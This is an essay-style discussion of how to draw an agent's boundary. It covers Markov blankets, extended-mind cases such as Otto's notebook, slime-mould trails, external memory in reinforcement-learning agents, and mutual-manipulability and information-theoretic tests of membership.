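Scott Garrabrant doubts that a boundary splits neatly into an active and a passive part. He expects some features to seem controlled by both sides or by neither. The tip of a cane, for example, seems to be controlled by both, since the user swings it and the kerb stops it. Critch suggests dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for sharing a result among its contributors, and assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more. This always produces an answer, but Garrabrant isn't sure that the resulting categories are natural.

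### A knife picked up and put down

An invented example shows how Critch's measures treat a tool. In one hour, a cook uses a knife for five minutes and leaves it on the counter for the other 55. In each minute that it lies there, a child has a 0.1 probability of moving it while the cook isn't looking. The knife is equally likely to be sharp or blunt, and the cook can't tell which by sight.

If the knife is always part of the cook's interior, the child can affect her interior without going through her senses. Each minute the knife is on the counter adds about 0.47 bits of infiltration, for an average of 0.43 bits per minute over the hour. If the knife is part of her interior only while she holds it, the child causes no infiltration while it lies on the counter. But when she picks it up, its sharpness changes from a fact about the environment to a fact about her interior. That adds one bit,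 or 0.017 bits per minute over the hour. The movable boundary is therefore better when judged by average infiltration, but the permanent one is better when judged by the maximum, since its worst minute adds only 0.47 bits.

The cook can avoid the leak at pick-up if the knife is briefly part of her passive boundary, while she feels how it cuts, before it becomes part of her interior. The environment is allowed to influence the passive boundary, and the passive boundary is allowed to influence the interior, so neither step counts as infiltration. The knife can pass through the active boundary on its way back to the counter. With these intermediate steps, the movable boundary doesn't leak through the knife.

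A boundary that always leaves the knife outside also has low leakage, provided that everything the knife does to the cook reaches her through touch and sight. So Clark's idea that people redraw their boundaries when they take up tools is mathematically acceptable, but low leakage gives no reason to prefer it to the view that the cook's boundary stays the same when she grips a knife.

### A notebook left at home

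Suppose Otto goes to a café and leaves his notebook on the kitchen table. The contents of the notebook are as well defined as the temperature of Otto's skin, so a computed boundary can include the page even though it is two miles away. Critch doesn't require the interior to be in one piece, and having separate pieces isn't a serious problem in itself, since a country can have islands. But, as with Ada's calendar, a visitor who alters an entry changes one of extended Otto's internal states while Otto sits in the café unaware of it.

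Otto and the notebook page don't influence each other while they are apart. His memory is still correlated with the page because he wrote the entry, but it is correlated in the same way with a letter he posted to a friend last year. Correlation alone is therefore no reason to include the page within his boundary, unless we also include the letter.

A better reason is that Otto would use the notebook if he needed the address. In the café he can't, so it fails Clark and Chalmers's condition of easy access. An analyst could include the notebook only when it is within reach, but then Otto stops believing that the museum is on 53rd Street when he leaves home without it, and believes it again when he returns. Inga can't consult her memory in deep sleep, yet few people would say that she loses her beliefs every night. A supporter of the extended mind might count the notebook as long as Otto *normally*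 has it with him. That is reasonable, but it comes from a view about what beliefs are, not from Markov blankets, since "the notebook, wherever it is" and "the notebook, when within reach" both define variables that have blankets.

Allowing boundaries to be gradual doesn't help much here. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, assigns each point in space a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close inside and outside are to being independent given a local blanket. This suits an object with a blurred edge, but a map with one dense patch around Otto and another around the kitchen table doesn't show whether the two patches belong to one agent.

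### Learning the labels from data

In all these examples, somebody wrote down the rule for where the boundary runs. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to learn that rule from data. They want to answer critics who say that blankets suit only things with fixed edges. One such critic, Nave (2022), argues in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* that living systems continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, so stable blankets are not a feature of organisms.

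Their algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperatures at points along a fuse. It summarises the environment, the boundary and the interior of an object by a few hidden variables each, *s*, *b* and *z*. Every element also has a label at each moment, which determines which of the three summaries drives its measurements. The summaries change according to

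$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ b' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix} + \text{constant} + \text{noise}$$

The zeros keep the environment and the interior from influencing each other directly. The model also restricts the labels in a similar way, so an element can't change from environment to interior, or back, without first becoming part of the boundary. The cook's knife took this same route, which kept it from leaking. The algorithm estimates the labels given the summaries, then the summaries given the labels. It then adjusts the other quantities in the model and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each dataset and kept the run that scored best as an explanation of the data.

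Eisenstat's argument doesn't apply to this method, because the blanket separates the summaries rather than the places. The left cell of the corridor can be part of the environment before the agent arrives and part of the interior afterwards. It would have to be part of the boundary for a moment in between, so the measurements must be frequent enough to include one when the agent is halfway in.

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulations, including a Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end sends another out at the far end. An older method with fixed labels always found a single object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, on either side, and the still ones as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that had briefly picked up speed in a collision, so most of the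 time no ball was part of it. In the next most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both solutions match ways people see the toy, but they give different boundaries for the same data.

The burning fuse example is a reply to Friston's counterexample, the candle flame. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Some runs instead labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object, but these scored lower. Oddly, the summary of the environment tracked the flame's position better than the summary of the object's interior.

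For the Lorenz system, the data were the path of a single point that circles in one region and then in another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in the left region, "environment" in the right region and "boundary" as it moved between them. These labels mark phases of one thing's motion, so an "object" in this method need not have an inside.

The last test used a simulated soup of particles that gathers into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects, and it used five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight one. Eight particles kept changing labels as they moved between the nucleus and the membrane, so the method can follow an object while particles join and leave it. But it treated the membrane as a new object once its shape had changed, which is hard to reconcile with Clark's view that a caterpillar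 and the butterfly it becomes are one insect.

### What the algorithm takes for granted

Beck and Ramstead agree with the critics that having a blanket doesn't make something an object, and allowing blankets to move makes them even more numerous. They therefore add a principle of parsimony, preferring the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. This principle is a candidate for what Facchin calls criterion C, and a computer can score it, unlike the long-run criterion. But they say that although good labels are useful for prediction and compression, this doesn't give the labelled objects any metaphysical significance.

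This version of the algorithm isn't reliable for prediction, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge. It assumes linear dynamics and so treats every non-linear effect as noise. It also assumes that labels change independently of what the object is doing, so without fresh data the model soon can't determine which elements belong to what. For an agent that moves in response to what it senses, the algorithm can therefore describe where the boundary has been but not forecast where it will go.

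Their definition of a type of object resembles the parity principle. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries behave alike over time, whatever is inside. Otto with his notebook and Inga without one might interact with the street in the same way, and would then count as the same type. But the comparison works only if Otto's boundary already encloses the notebook, because at the boundary of his body he does a great deal of reading and writing that Inga doesn't do.

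When data are weak, other considerations have to help determine the boundary. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapts the algorithm for product designers by penalizing boundaries that don't meet the designer's requirements. If the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine the type of boundary, and a gradual change in them can change the type abruptly. In his model of a cup, the wall is the blanket and the hand holding it is part of the environment. That boundary makes sense for designing a cup, and it doesn't conflict with one that somebody studying the drinker might draw around the hand and cup together.

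To run the algorithm on Otto, a researcher would have to decide what to measure. If the data were the positions of objects, a notebook in his pocket would probably get the same label as Otto because it goes where he goes, but so would his coat and his keys. If the data were the words on the page and the direction he turns at each corner, the coat would get no label because the researcher wouldn't have measured it.

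## Measuring memory kept in the environment

Researchers can measure how much an agent relies on something in its surroundings by removing it, or making it useless, and seeing how much worse the agent does. They don't have to decide first where the agent ends. Biologists have done this with the trails of a slime mould, and computer scientists with marks that a simulated agent can see. Both groups describe what they found as memory outside the agent.

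### A slime mould in a trap

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that crawls over damp wood and leaves in search of food. It is a single giant cell with many nuclei and has no nervous system. As it moves, it leaves behind a mat of transparent, non-living slime. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether the organism uses this slime to track where it has been.

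The researchers first let slime moulds choose between the arms of a Y-shaped maze, with the same food at the end of each. When one arm was clean and the other had slime on it, 39 of 40 took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the slime moulds still went ahead and showed no preference, so slime deters them but doesn't stop them.

The main experiment used a test from robotics, a U-shaped barrier between the start and the goal. Sugar solution in a well behind the barrier spread through the agar jelly underneath it, so a slime mould that simply moved towards the sugar would enter the U and get stuck against the dry plastic. On clean agar it could escape by avoiding its own trail, which marked the dead end as explored. For half of the dishes, Reid and colleagues used agar that other slime moulds had already crawled over for two days, so a new trail didn't stand out and couldn't show where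 the slime mould had been.

Within 120 hours, 23 of the 24 slime moulds on clean agar reached the sugar, compared with eight of the 24 on coated agar. The coated group spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered. Average speeds were about the same in both groups, and without the trap, all but one slime mould in each group reached the sugar, in similar times. This suggests that the coating neither slowed them down nor hid the sugar from them. The trail therefore seems to matter specifically for getting out of the trap.

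*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime mould cognition, defines memory broadly as the means by which information is stored and retrieved. The slime mould's trail is memory by this definition, and so are many other marks. The Conversation compares the trail to the chemical mark that a honeybee leaves on a flower it has emptied, and to the urine that wolves and foxes leave where they have dug up stored food. But the definition leaves open whether the store is part of the organism that uses it.

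### Whose memory the trail is

In *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, Sims and Kiverstein (2021) argue that the slime mould's use of its trail is extended cognition. If they are right, extended cognition doesn't require a brain. They also suggest that storing spatial information outside the body may have been an evolutionary precursor to storing it inside. We can't tell from living slime moulds which came first, because they seem to do both. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, tubes inside the cell thicken near food, and the cell can later use this change when it finds more food in the same direction.

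It is harder to say whose memory a trail holds than whose memory a thickened tube holds. In the Y-maze, slime moulds avoided slime from a separate culture of the same laboratory stock. In *Memories without brains*, Sims argues that the memory belongs to whichever slime mould uses the trail, and that a trail no slime mould encounters again was never a memory. He and Kiverstein call this process "memory making", because the trail becomes a memory only when a slime mould encounters it and steers by it. He cautiously compares this to people acting on maps and manuals that others have made.

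This rule gives every trail an owner, but it counts too many things as memories. A driver who obeys a one-way sign is using a mark that someone else left to guide her, so by Sims's rule the sign would seem to be part of her memory. Sims could restrict the rule to traces left by close relatives, as the slime mould's often are. But kinship doesn't explain why following a trail counts as remembering, though it may explain why evolution favoured such trails. The rule also fits Otto badly. Clark and Chalmers counted his entry as a belief even while the notebook was closed, but under the rule a trail is not a memory until somebody uses it.

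Sims also cites a 2013 follow-up experiment in which slime moulds crossed slime to reach egg yolk, a richer food. He infers that they weigh the trail against other information rather than reacting to it by reflex. That inference is reasonable, but organisms also weigh cues, just as the driver may ignore the one-way sign in an emergency. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes the secretion as a possible "self-produced cue". That description fits all of these results without making the slime part of the slime mould.

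### One bit on either side of the line

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The system's designer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, and this boundary needn't follow the edge of a body. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, count even a robot's camera as part of the agent's environment.

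A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and a memoryless policy depends only on the present observation. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave such a policy a few bits of memory that it could read as part of its observation and change by its actions. They compared this to tying a string around a finger, or putting a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work.

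One of their test problems has a cart that must drive along a track from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The cart can't see whether it is loaded. Halfway along the track it should go right if it is empty and left if it is full, but the view is the same in both cases. One bit is enough to solve the problem:

| Cart sees | Bit before | Bit after | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading point | 0 or 1 | 1 | right |
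| Track in between | 1 | 1 | right |
| Loading point | 0 or 1 | 0 | left |
| Track in between | 0 | 0 | left |

Peshkin and colleagues call the policy the "internal agent" and the policy together with its bits the "entire agent". The bit is outside the first and inside the second. Either way, if *o* is what the cart sees, *m* the bit and *a* the move, the same probabilities describe what happens:

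$$p(a_t, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t)$$

If we draw the agent's boundary around the policy alone, the agent observes the old bit and writes the new one as an action. If the boundary also includes the bit, then the bit is an internal state and the agent has a memory. The cart moves the same way in both cases, so no record of its behaviour, however long, could be evidence for one boundary over the other.

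Where the agent's boundary is drawn starts to matter if something else can change the bit. The larger agent then needs another input, as Otto did when a friend could write in his notebook. The boundary also affects how much one thinks the agent has to learn. Suppose the cart can distinguish three kinds of place and move in two directions. A table with one value for each combination has six entries. Peshkin and colleagues added the bit to the input and added two actions to set and clear it, which would increase this table to 24 entries. External memory lets the policy solve a problem it couldn't solve before, but the policy has to be larger to use it.

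Writing to memory can also take time. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) points out that an agent that changes its memory by a separate action does nothing else in its environment during that step. The alternative is to pair every ordinary action with every possible setting of the memory. The agent can then move and write at once, but each additional bit of memory doubles the number of actions it has to choose from.

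### Observations that guarantee a past

Martin and colleagues don't give their agents special memory bits. They ask whether marks that an agent simply sees can let it manage with less capacity of its own. They use the word artifact for an observation that guarantees an earlier, different one. In symbols, *o* is an artifact of *o′* if, at every time *t*,

$$O_t = o \;\Rightarrow\; O_{t'} = o' \text{ for some earlier time } t'$$

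In one example, a reader called Alice folds down the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain that she has seen it unfolded before.

Their main mathematical result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns how much of its history an agent has to represent. Let *H* be a history of *m* observations that contains an artifact, together with the actions taken. The theorem asserts that there is a shorter history *H′*, with *m* − 1 observations, that is equally informative about the next observation:

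$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

To prove it, Martin and colleagues remove the observation that the artifact guarantees. If that observation occurred *k* steps ago, then by the chain rule for information

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$$

The last term is the information the removed observation would add beyond the rest of the history. It is zero because the artifact is still in that history and determines what the removed observation was. A history with several artifacts can lose one observation per artifact, provided that the artifacts guarantee different observations.

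The proof requires the artifact to show when the earlier observation occurred, but the definition doesn't require this. Suppose Alice reads on Monday, on Tuesday or on both days, with equal probability, and sees the folded page on Wednesday. The fold guarantees that she has read at least once. But if we delete Tuesday's observation, and Monday's shows that she was reading, the fold doesn't reveal whether she also read on Tuesday. The deleted observation then contains one bit of information that the rest of the history lacks, and that bit could matter to what she sees next. The proof works for artifacts that also show when the observation occurred.

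The definition also excludes marks that are useful but imperfect. Otto's page is not an artifact, for example, because his pen sometimes skips. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave partial information to future work. The limit also affects their comparison, because they define an "artifactless copy" of an environment as one in which noise, however slight, has made every such guarantee less than certain. A trail that is right 99.9% of the time would therefore not count as an artifact, though an agent could rely on it almost as well as on a perfect one.

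The definition also includes too much. If an agent always starts in the same place, its first observation is always the same, so any different observation later guarantees that the first one occurred. Nearly everything the agent sees then counts as an artifact, even if no one has left a mark.

### Capacity saved by a visible path

Martin and colleagues hold that an agent externalizes memory if it would need more internal capacity to do equally well without the artifacts. They measure capacity by the number of adjustable weights the agent uses to estimate how good each action is. In practice, they look for cases where a smaller agent with visible marks outperforms a larger agent of the same design without them.

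Martin and colleagues' agents had to find a hidden goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black pixels, and the agent saw a 24-by-24-pixel image of its own cell and the eight around it. It couldn't see walls, the goal or its own position. Each time it reached the goal, it received a reward of 1 and returned to the starting cell. It received no other reward, so its total reward is the number of times it reached the goal. Martin and colleagues ran every agent 30 times, each time with different random initial weights.

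They tested two designs. Linear Q-learning estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of the pixels, with one weight per pixel for each action. A deep Q-network, or DQN, uses a neural network instead of the sum. The linear agents' average total rewards, rounded, were:

| Visible in the grid | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
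| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own fading path | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights per action reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the smaller agent externalized *at most* 48 weights per action, the difference between the two. That difference looks like a minimum instead, because an agent without the path would need more than 64 weights per action to match the smaller agent's score of 6,467. An agent with 256 did match it. Going by the sizes in the table, the path saved between 48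 and 240 weights per action.

The other fixed marks also helped. These were a path produced by a random walk, a misleading path that headed towards the goal and then veered off, and landmarks in shapes such as circles and diamonds. Martin and colleagues found at least one statistically significant saving with each of these for linear agents, and significant savings with all except the misleading path for DQN agents. They argue that agents therefore do more than follow paths, since following a random or misleading one would bring no benefit.

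That conclusion seems right, but it makes "memory" a less natural name for what the agents gained. With 576 weights, the misleading path did as well as the shortest one. Landmarks contain no information about where the agent has been. The faint background patterns are hard to use, and shapes and lines make it easier to tell one cell from another. An agent that recognises its location more easily needs fewer weights to learn what to do there, even if nothing in the scene records its past.

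The way Martin and colleagues varied capacity adds to this doubt. They made a linear agent smaller by cropping its view, so an agent with 16 weights saw only a four-by-four-pixel square in the middle of its own cell. Larger agents could therefore see more as well as learn more, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The DQN agents don't have this problem, because all of them saw the full image. Their gains were smaller. With 16 units per layer, a two-layer network averaged 4,191 with the shortest path visible and 3,734 without it. A three-layer network without the path averaged 3,658. But without a path, three layers did worse than two at every width, so beating the three-layer network doesn't show that the path replaced useful capacity. The path helped these agents, but it is much less clear how many weights it could replace.

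### The path that the agent makes itself

In the last experiment, the agent drew the path as it moved. Each step marked eight pixels between the old cell and the new one, and marked pixels vanished at random over time. At the rates Martin and colleagues report, a mark has about an even chance of surviving for 100 steps. The shortest route between any two cells takes at most 24 steps, so marks could last for several efficient trips. The experiment used only linear agents because DQN didn't learn a good policy in a grid that kept changing.

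The result was significant for agents with 256 weights. With the fading path they averaged 7,599, against 6,434 for agents with 400 weights and no path. However, agents without a path did worse with 400 weights than with 256, which makes the larger agent an easy one to beat. Martin and colleagues' formal definition asks for a comparison with agents of the same size or smaller. Without a path, agents with 256 weights averaged 6,842. A rough calculation from the reported averages and standard errors gives that difference a one-sided p-value of about 0.08, which misses their threshold of 0.05. (The one significant result for linear agents with landmarks has the same weakness.)

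Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence of externalization at 400 weights, at the 0.11 level. The basis for this is unclear, because the only larger linear agent, with 576 weights, averaged 7,784 without a path, more than the 7,639 that the 400-weight agent averaged with the fading path. When both agents have 400 weights, the one with the path does clearly better, by about 1,200. So the fading path probably helps, but the evidence that it replaces any particular amount of internal capacity is weak.

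This experiment nevertheless matters most for external memory, because it is the only one in which the agent writes what it later reads. In the others, the experimenter drew the paths before the agent started. An agent that follows the shortest path is like a tourist using a map in a city she has never visited. The map saves her a lot of effort, but she isn't *remembering* the city. Under Sims's rule, the path could still be the agent's memory, because the agent uses it. Anyone who thinks that remembering requires some connection with one's own past would regard the fixed paths as instructions instead.

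Martin and colleagues address this with three conditions from Sims and Kiverstein. A memory must be useful and open to change, and some process must select what is relevant. The fixed paths are useful, and learning can select what matters in them, but the agent can't change them. Martin and colleagues suggest that the conditions may need refining, because reading appears more fundamental than writing when an agent learns to navigate. It seems simpler to say that something an agent can only read may improve its performance without being its memory.

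Even the fading path differs from a notebook, because the agent marks the grid with every step, whether or not the mark will be useful, much as a slime mould leaves slime wherever it crawls. The agent receives no reward for leaving a trail. Peshkin and colleagues' cart learns when to change its bit, and Otto decides what to write down. Martin and colleagues leave the question of whether agents can learn to make marks on purpose to later work. Their trail also shows where the agent went but not in which direction.

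A further control could test whether the fading path helps because it records the agent's past or because it makes cells easier to recognise. Experimenters could show an agent a trail copied from another agent's run, with the same number of marks fading at the same rate. If the agent's own trail helped more than the copied one, the difference would come from information about its own past. Biologists could do the same with slime moulds by replacing the uniform coating with a single trail made by another slime mould in an identical trap.

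If the agent's own trail proved better, supporters of the embedded view could explain that too. The capacity an agent saves measures how much it relies on its environment, and they expect agents to rely on it heavily. This measure is more practical than long-run surprisal because an experimenter can vary the agent's size and compare scores, although the result depends on the agent's design and the sizes tested.

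The measure also assumes a boundary around the agent, since it counts only the weights inside it. Martin and colleagues keep that boundary and describe the memory as being in the environment. If we redraw the boundary to include the trail, the trail's storage counts too. The grid is 104 by 104 pixels, so the layer that holds the fading path has 10,816 places for a mark. The larger system therefore has more storage than an agent without a trail.

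## Tests of membership that do not start from a blanket

We can count the weights an agent saves by following a trail only after deciding which weights belong to the agent. Some philosophers hope to settle membership by experiment, using Craver's rule of mutual manipulability. Under this rule, changing a part must change the whole activity, and changing the activity must change the part. David Kaplan argued in 2012 that the rule could show whether minds extend, and Japyassú and Laland later applied it to spiders' webs. Krickel writes in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that the debate had stalled because nobody could agree on what makes a process cognitive, so some philosophers turned to the question of what makes something a part.

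### Changing the part and changing the activity

Craver took the rule from experimental practice in neuroscience, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) describe in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. In a bottom-up experiment, researchers stimulate or inhibit a component and watch the activity. In a top-down experiment, they start the activity, for instance by giving someone a task, and watch the component. Craver uses the rule to exclude the extra blood that flows to a busy brain region because, he argues, preventing the increase would not stop the person from doing the task. Excluding this extra blood is more plausible than excluding blood flow in general, as Japyassú and Laland do.

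Otto's notebook seems to pass both tests. If an experimenter changes "53rd" to "51st" in the notebook, Otto walks to 51st Street. If she asks him to go to the museum, he takes the notebook out and opens it. But a street sign on his route nearly passes too. If she turns the sign round, he goes the wrong way, and if she asks him to go to the museum, he reads the sign. Reading the sign doesn't alter it, but looking up an address doesn't alter the marks on the page either. If we require the marks to change, the notebook is no longer part of *finding the museum*, though it is still part of *keeping track of addresses*, which includes writing them down. So the result depends on which activity we choose and what we count as a change.

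The rule can also include things that have little to do with thinking. The pavement affects Otto's walk, and his walk puts weight on the pavement, but nobody would call this evidence for an extended mind. Krickel calls this the "challenge of trivial extendedness" and concludes that mutual manipulability alone is not enough to determine whether cognition extends.

### Interventions that reach the parts directly

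A more technical objection is that the top-down experiments can't meet Craver's own requirement that interventions be ideal, as the philosopher Woodward defines them. An ideal intervention on the whole activity affects a part only by way of the whole. But the whole can't change unless some of its parts change, so whatever changes the whole also affects the parts more directly. For example, we might intervene on the remembering that Otto and his notebook do together by asking Otto where the museum is. The question first affects his ears, then his brain, then the hand that opens the notebook, because the remembering isn't a separate thing that we could change first.

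Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that Craver's rule, combined with Woodward's theory, implies either that nothing is a constituent of anything or that being a constituent is a form of causing. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* points out that allowing fat-handed interventions without further restrictions leaves open what the parts are. For example, the question about the museum may also raise Otto's pulse, and the rise alone doesn't tell us whether his pulse is part of the remembering or a side effect.

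*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* argues that something must be wrong with the objection, since scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time. Scientists do perform these experiments and learn a lot from them, but that doesn't show that the experiments meet Woodward's definition. Krickel has suggested splitting the activity into phases, with a variable for each. An experimenter could then change an early phase, such as Otto's hearing the question, and watch a later part, such as the notebook opening. This makes the experiment intelligible, but it also makes the link between activity and part look like ordinary cause and effect.

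Craver and colleagues accept that consequence to some extent in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). As Baumgartner and Casini explain, they now treat an activity as a relation between an input and an output, and a constituent as something causally between the two. Three experiments together can identify one. For Otto, the input might be a request to go to the museum and the output his setting off for 53rd Street:

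1. Make the request while keeping the notebook shut, and see whether he fails to set off for 53rd Street.
2. Open the notebook at the right page without making the request, and see whether he sets off.
3. Make the request, leave everything else alone, and see whether he opens the notebook and sets off.

The notebook's role in the first two experiments must also match its role in the third. Otto's notebook would probably pass, although the second result is doubtful because an address gives him no reason to go there. Gillett et al. (2022) recommend this version for finding the boundaries of cognition. Baumgartner and Casini object that it can identify constituents but can't exclude anything. A person can lose one kidney without harm because the other takes over, yet Craver and colleagues still count both as constituents, so failing an experiment doesn't show that a part isn't a constituent.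 This is a serious drawback for anyone worried about cognitive bloat. Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, which distinguishes constitution from causation and is meant to exclude as well as include.

Another reply gives up the sharp distinction between causing something and being part of it. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* treats mutual manipulability as continuous reciprocal causation, in which two things keep influencing each other, and holds that in dynamic systems such causation can make a cause a constituent. This fits a musician and her instrument better than Otto and his notebook, because the notebook stays in his pocket most of the day. It also risks implying that two people in a lively conversation are parts of each other's minds.

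### How much the outside adds to a prediction

Statistical measures avoid the problem of clean interventions because they need only observations. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to identify individuals without knowing what life there looks like. They consider cells, organisms and colonies rather than minds, and allow individuality to come in degrees and at several levels at once.

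The visitors would divide their measurements into a system *S* and an environment *E* in any way they liked. They would then calculate how much the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next state for someone who already knows its present state:

$$nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$$

When this quantity is zero, the system is informationally closed. The environment can still affect a closed system if the system's own state already predicts the effect. Krakauer and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the analyst has chosen the wrong unit. They also measure autonomy, which is how well the system's present state predicts its next one, *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ). Adding variables to a system can never lower its autonomy, so they recommend enlarging the system only until adding more variables stops improving the prediction.

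For closure, adding a part has a cost as well as a benefit. If Δ*S* is the new part and *E′* the remaining environment, then

$$nC' = nC - I(S_{n+1}; \Delta S_n \mid S_n) + I(\Delta S_{n+1}; E'_n \mid \Delta S_n, S_{n+1}, S_n)$$

The middle term is the information flow that used to cross the boundary and is now internal. The last term is the new flow from the environment into the added part. The system becomes more closed only if the middle term is larger than the last.

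The half-forgotten opening hours show what this means for Otto, whose pen erred with probability 0.1 and whose memory flipped with probability 0.3. (The figures below continue that invented example and do not come from Krakauer and colleagues.) He now opens the notebook and adopts whatever the page says. His memory before reading shares 0.075 bits with the page, so if the page is outside him, it supplies the rest:

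$$I(m_2; n_1 \mid m_1) = 1 - 0.075 = 0.925 \text{ bits}$$

Here *m*₁ is his memory before he reads, *n*₁ is the page and *m*₂ is his memory afterwards. If the page is inside the system, the system already contains everything that determines what he will believe, so the outside supplies nothing.

Suppose that as Otto reads, a friend with a pen has a 0.1 chance of reversing the entry for next time, and her present state determines whether she does. Including the notebook then removes 0.925 bits of inflow and adds about 0.47, so Otto with his notebook is still more closed than Otto alone. If her chance of reversing the entry were 0.34, the two flows would be equal and the two boundaries would be equally closed.

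### The notebook and the street sign

On his way to the museum, Otto comes to a street sign that city workers put up. It shows whether the museum is to the left or the right. He has no idea which until he reads the sign, and he believes it. The sign supplies one full bit of information, and including it in the system removes that bit of inflow. Closure therefore gives a slightly better reason to include the sign than to include Otto's notebook.

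The difference of 0.075 bits is what little Otto still remembers of the entry. Closure favours including whatever gives a system information it doesn't already have. If he never forgot and his pen never skipped, the page would add no information, and closure would give no reason to include it. Krakauer and colleagues think that adding someone else's limbs, or the metabolism of an organism's favourite prey, would probably not improve predictions of the organism. However, a sign that someone is about to obey does improve such predictions.

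What sets the notebook apart is that Otto wrote in it. A writing test could therefore ask how much the page tells us about his memory at the time of writing, *m*₀:

$$I(m_0; n_1) = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

For the sign the answer is zero.

Krakauer and colleagues have a related measure. They call a system sufficient if its past adds nothing to a prediction of its next state once we know its present state. Otto without his notebook is not sufficient, because what he knew when he wrote the entry helps to predict what he will believe after reading it. The inflow from the page therefore has two components:

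| Bits of information | Notebook page | Street sign |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the prediction of Otto's next memory | 0.925 | 1 |
| Portion his earlier memory could also have supplied | 0.456 | 0 |
| Portion new to him | 0.469 | 1 |
| About his earlier memory (the writing test) | 0.531 | 0 |

The 0.456 bits are information that Otto wrote down and gets back when he reads. The 0.469 bits that are new to him come only from uncertainty about whether the pen skipped. The information he gets back seems closer to what people mean by a memory aid than closure does. But it would drop to zero if Otto never forgot anything, whereas the writing test would still give 0.531 bits.

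Neither figure proves that Otto wrote anything. If he had walked past the sign yesterday, his earlier memory would match it, and the sign would pass the writing test too. A photocopy of the notebook in his sister's drawer would get all the same scores as the original, even though he never looks at it. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) starts from a similar problem in cellular automata. Content can't distinguish two exact copies of an object, so the paper proposes separating individuals by what happens under interventions. It notes that the problem doesn't arise for measures that consider one candidate individual at a time, but we face it when we have to choose between Otto with his notebook and Otto with the photocopy.

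The remedy is to test influence in both directions. An experimenter can change what Otto believes before he writes and check whether the page changes, then change the page and check whether his later belief changes. The sign fails the first test and the photocopy fails the second. This is the mutual manipulability test applied to a memory and a page instead of a whole and its part. Because neither the memory nor the page is part of the other, the experimenter can change each without directly changing the other. For that reason too, passing both tests shows only that Otto and the page influence each other, which supporters of the embedded view accept.

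### Blankets built from predictions

Friston's partition requires an analyst to sort variables into four groups and then check for independence. The sensory and active variables can instead come out of the calculation, as they do in *Causal blankets* by Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020). The analyst starts with two interacting processes, say Otto (*X*) and everything else (*Y*), and sorts Otto's possible pasts much as causal states do, but by what they predict about the outside. Two pasts *x* and *x′* belong together if

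$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y) = p(y_{t+1} \mid x', y)$$

for every past *y* of the outside and every next state *y*ₜ₊₁. The resulting groups are the values of the active variable. Grouping the outside's pasts by their effect on Otto gives the sensory variable, and the two variables together are the causal blanket. When Otto is about to read the entry, for example, all pages that say "yes" fall into one group, whatever the colour of the ink or the state of the binding.

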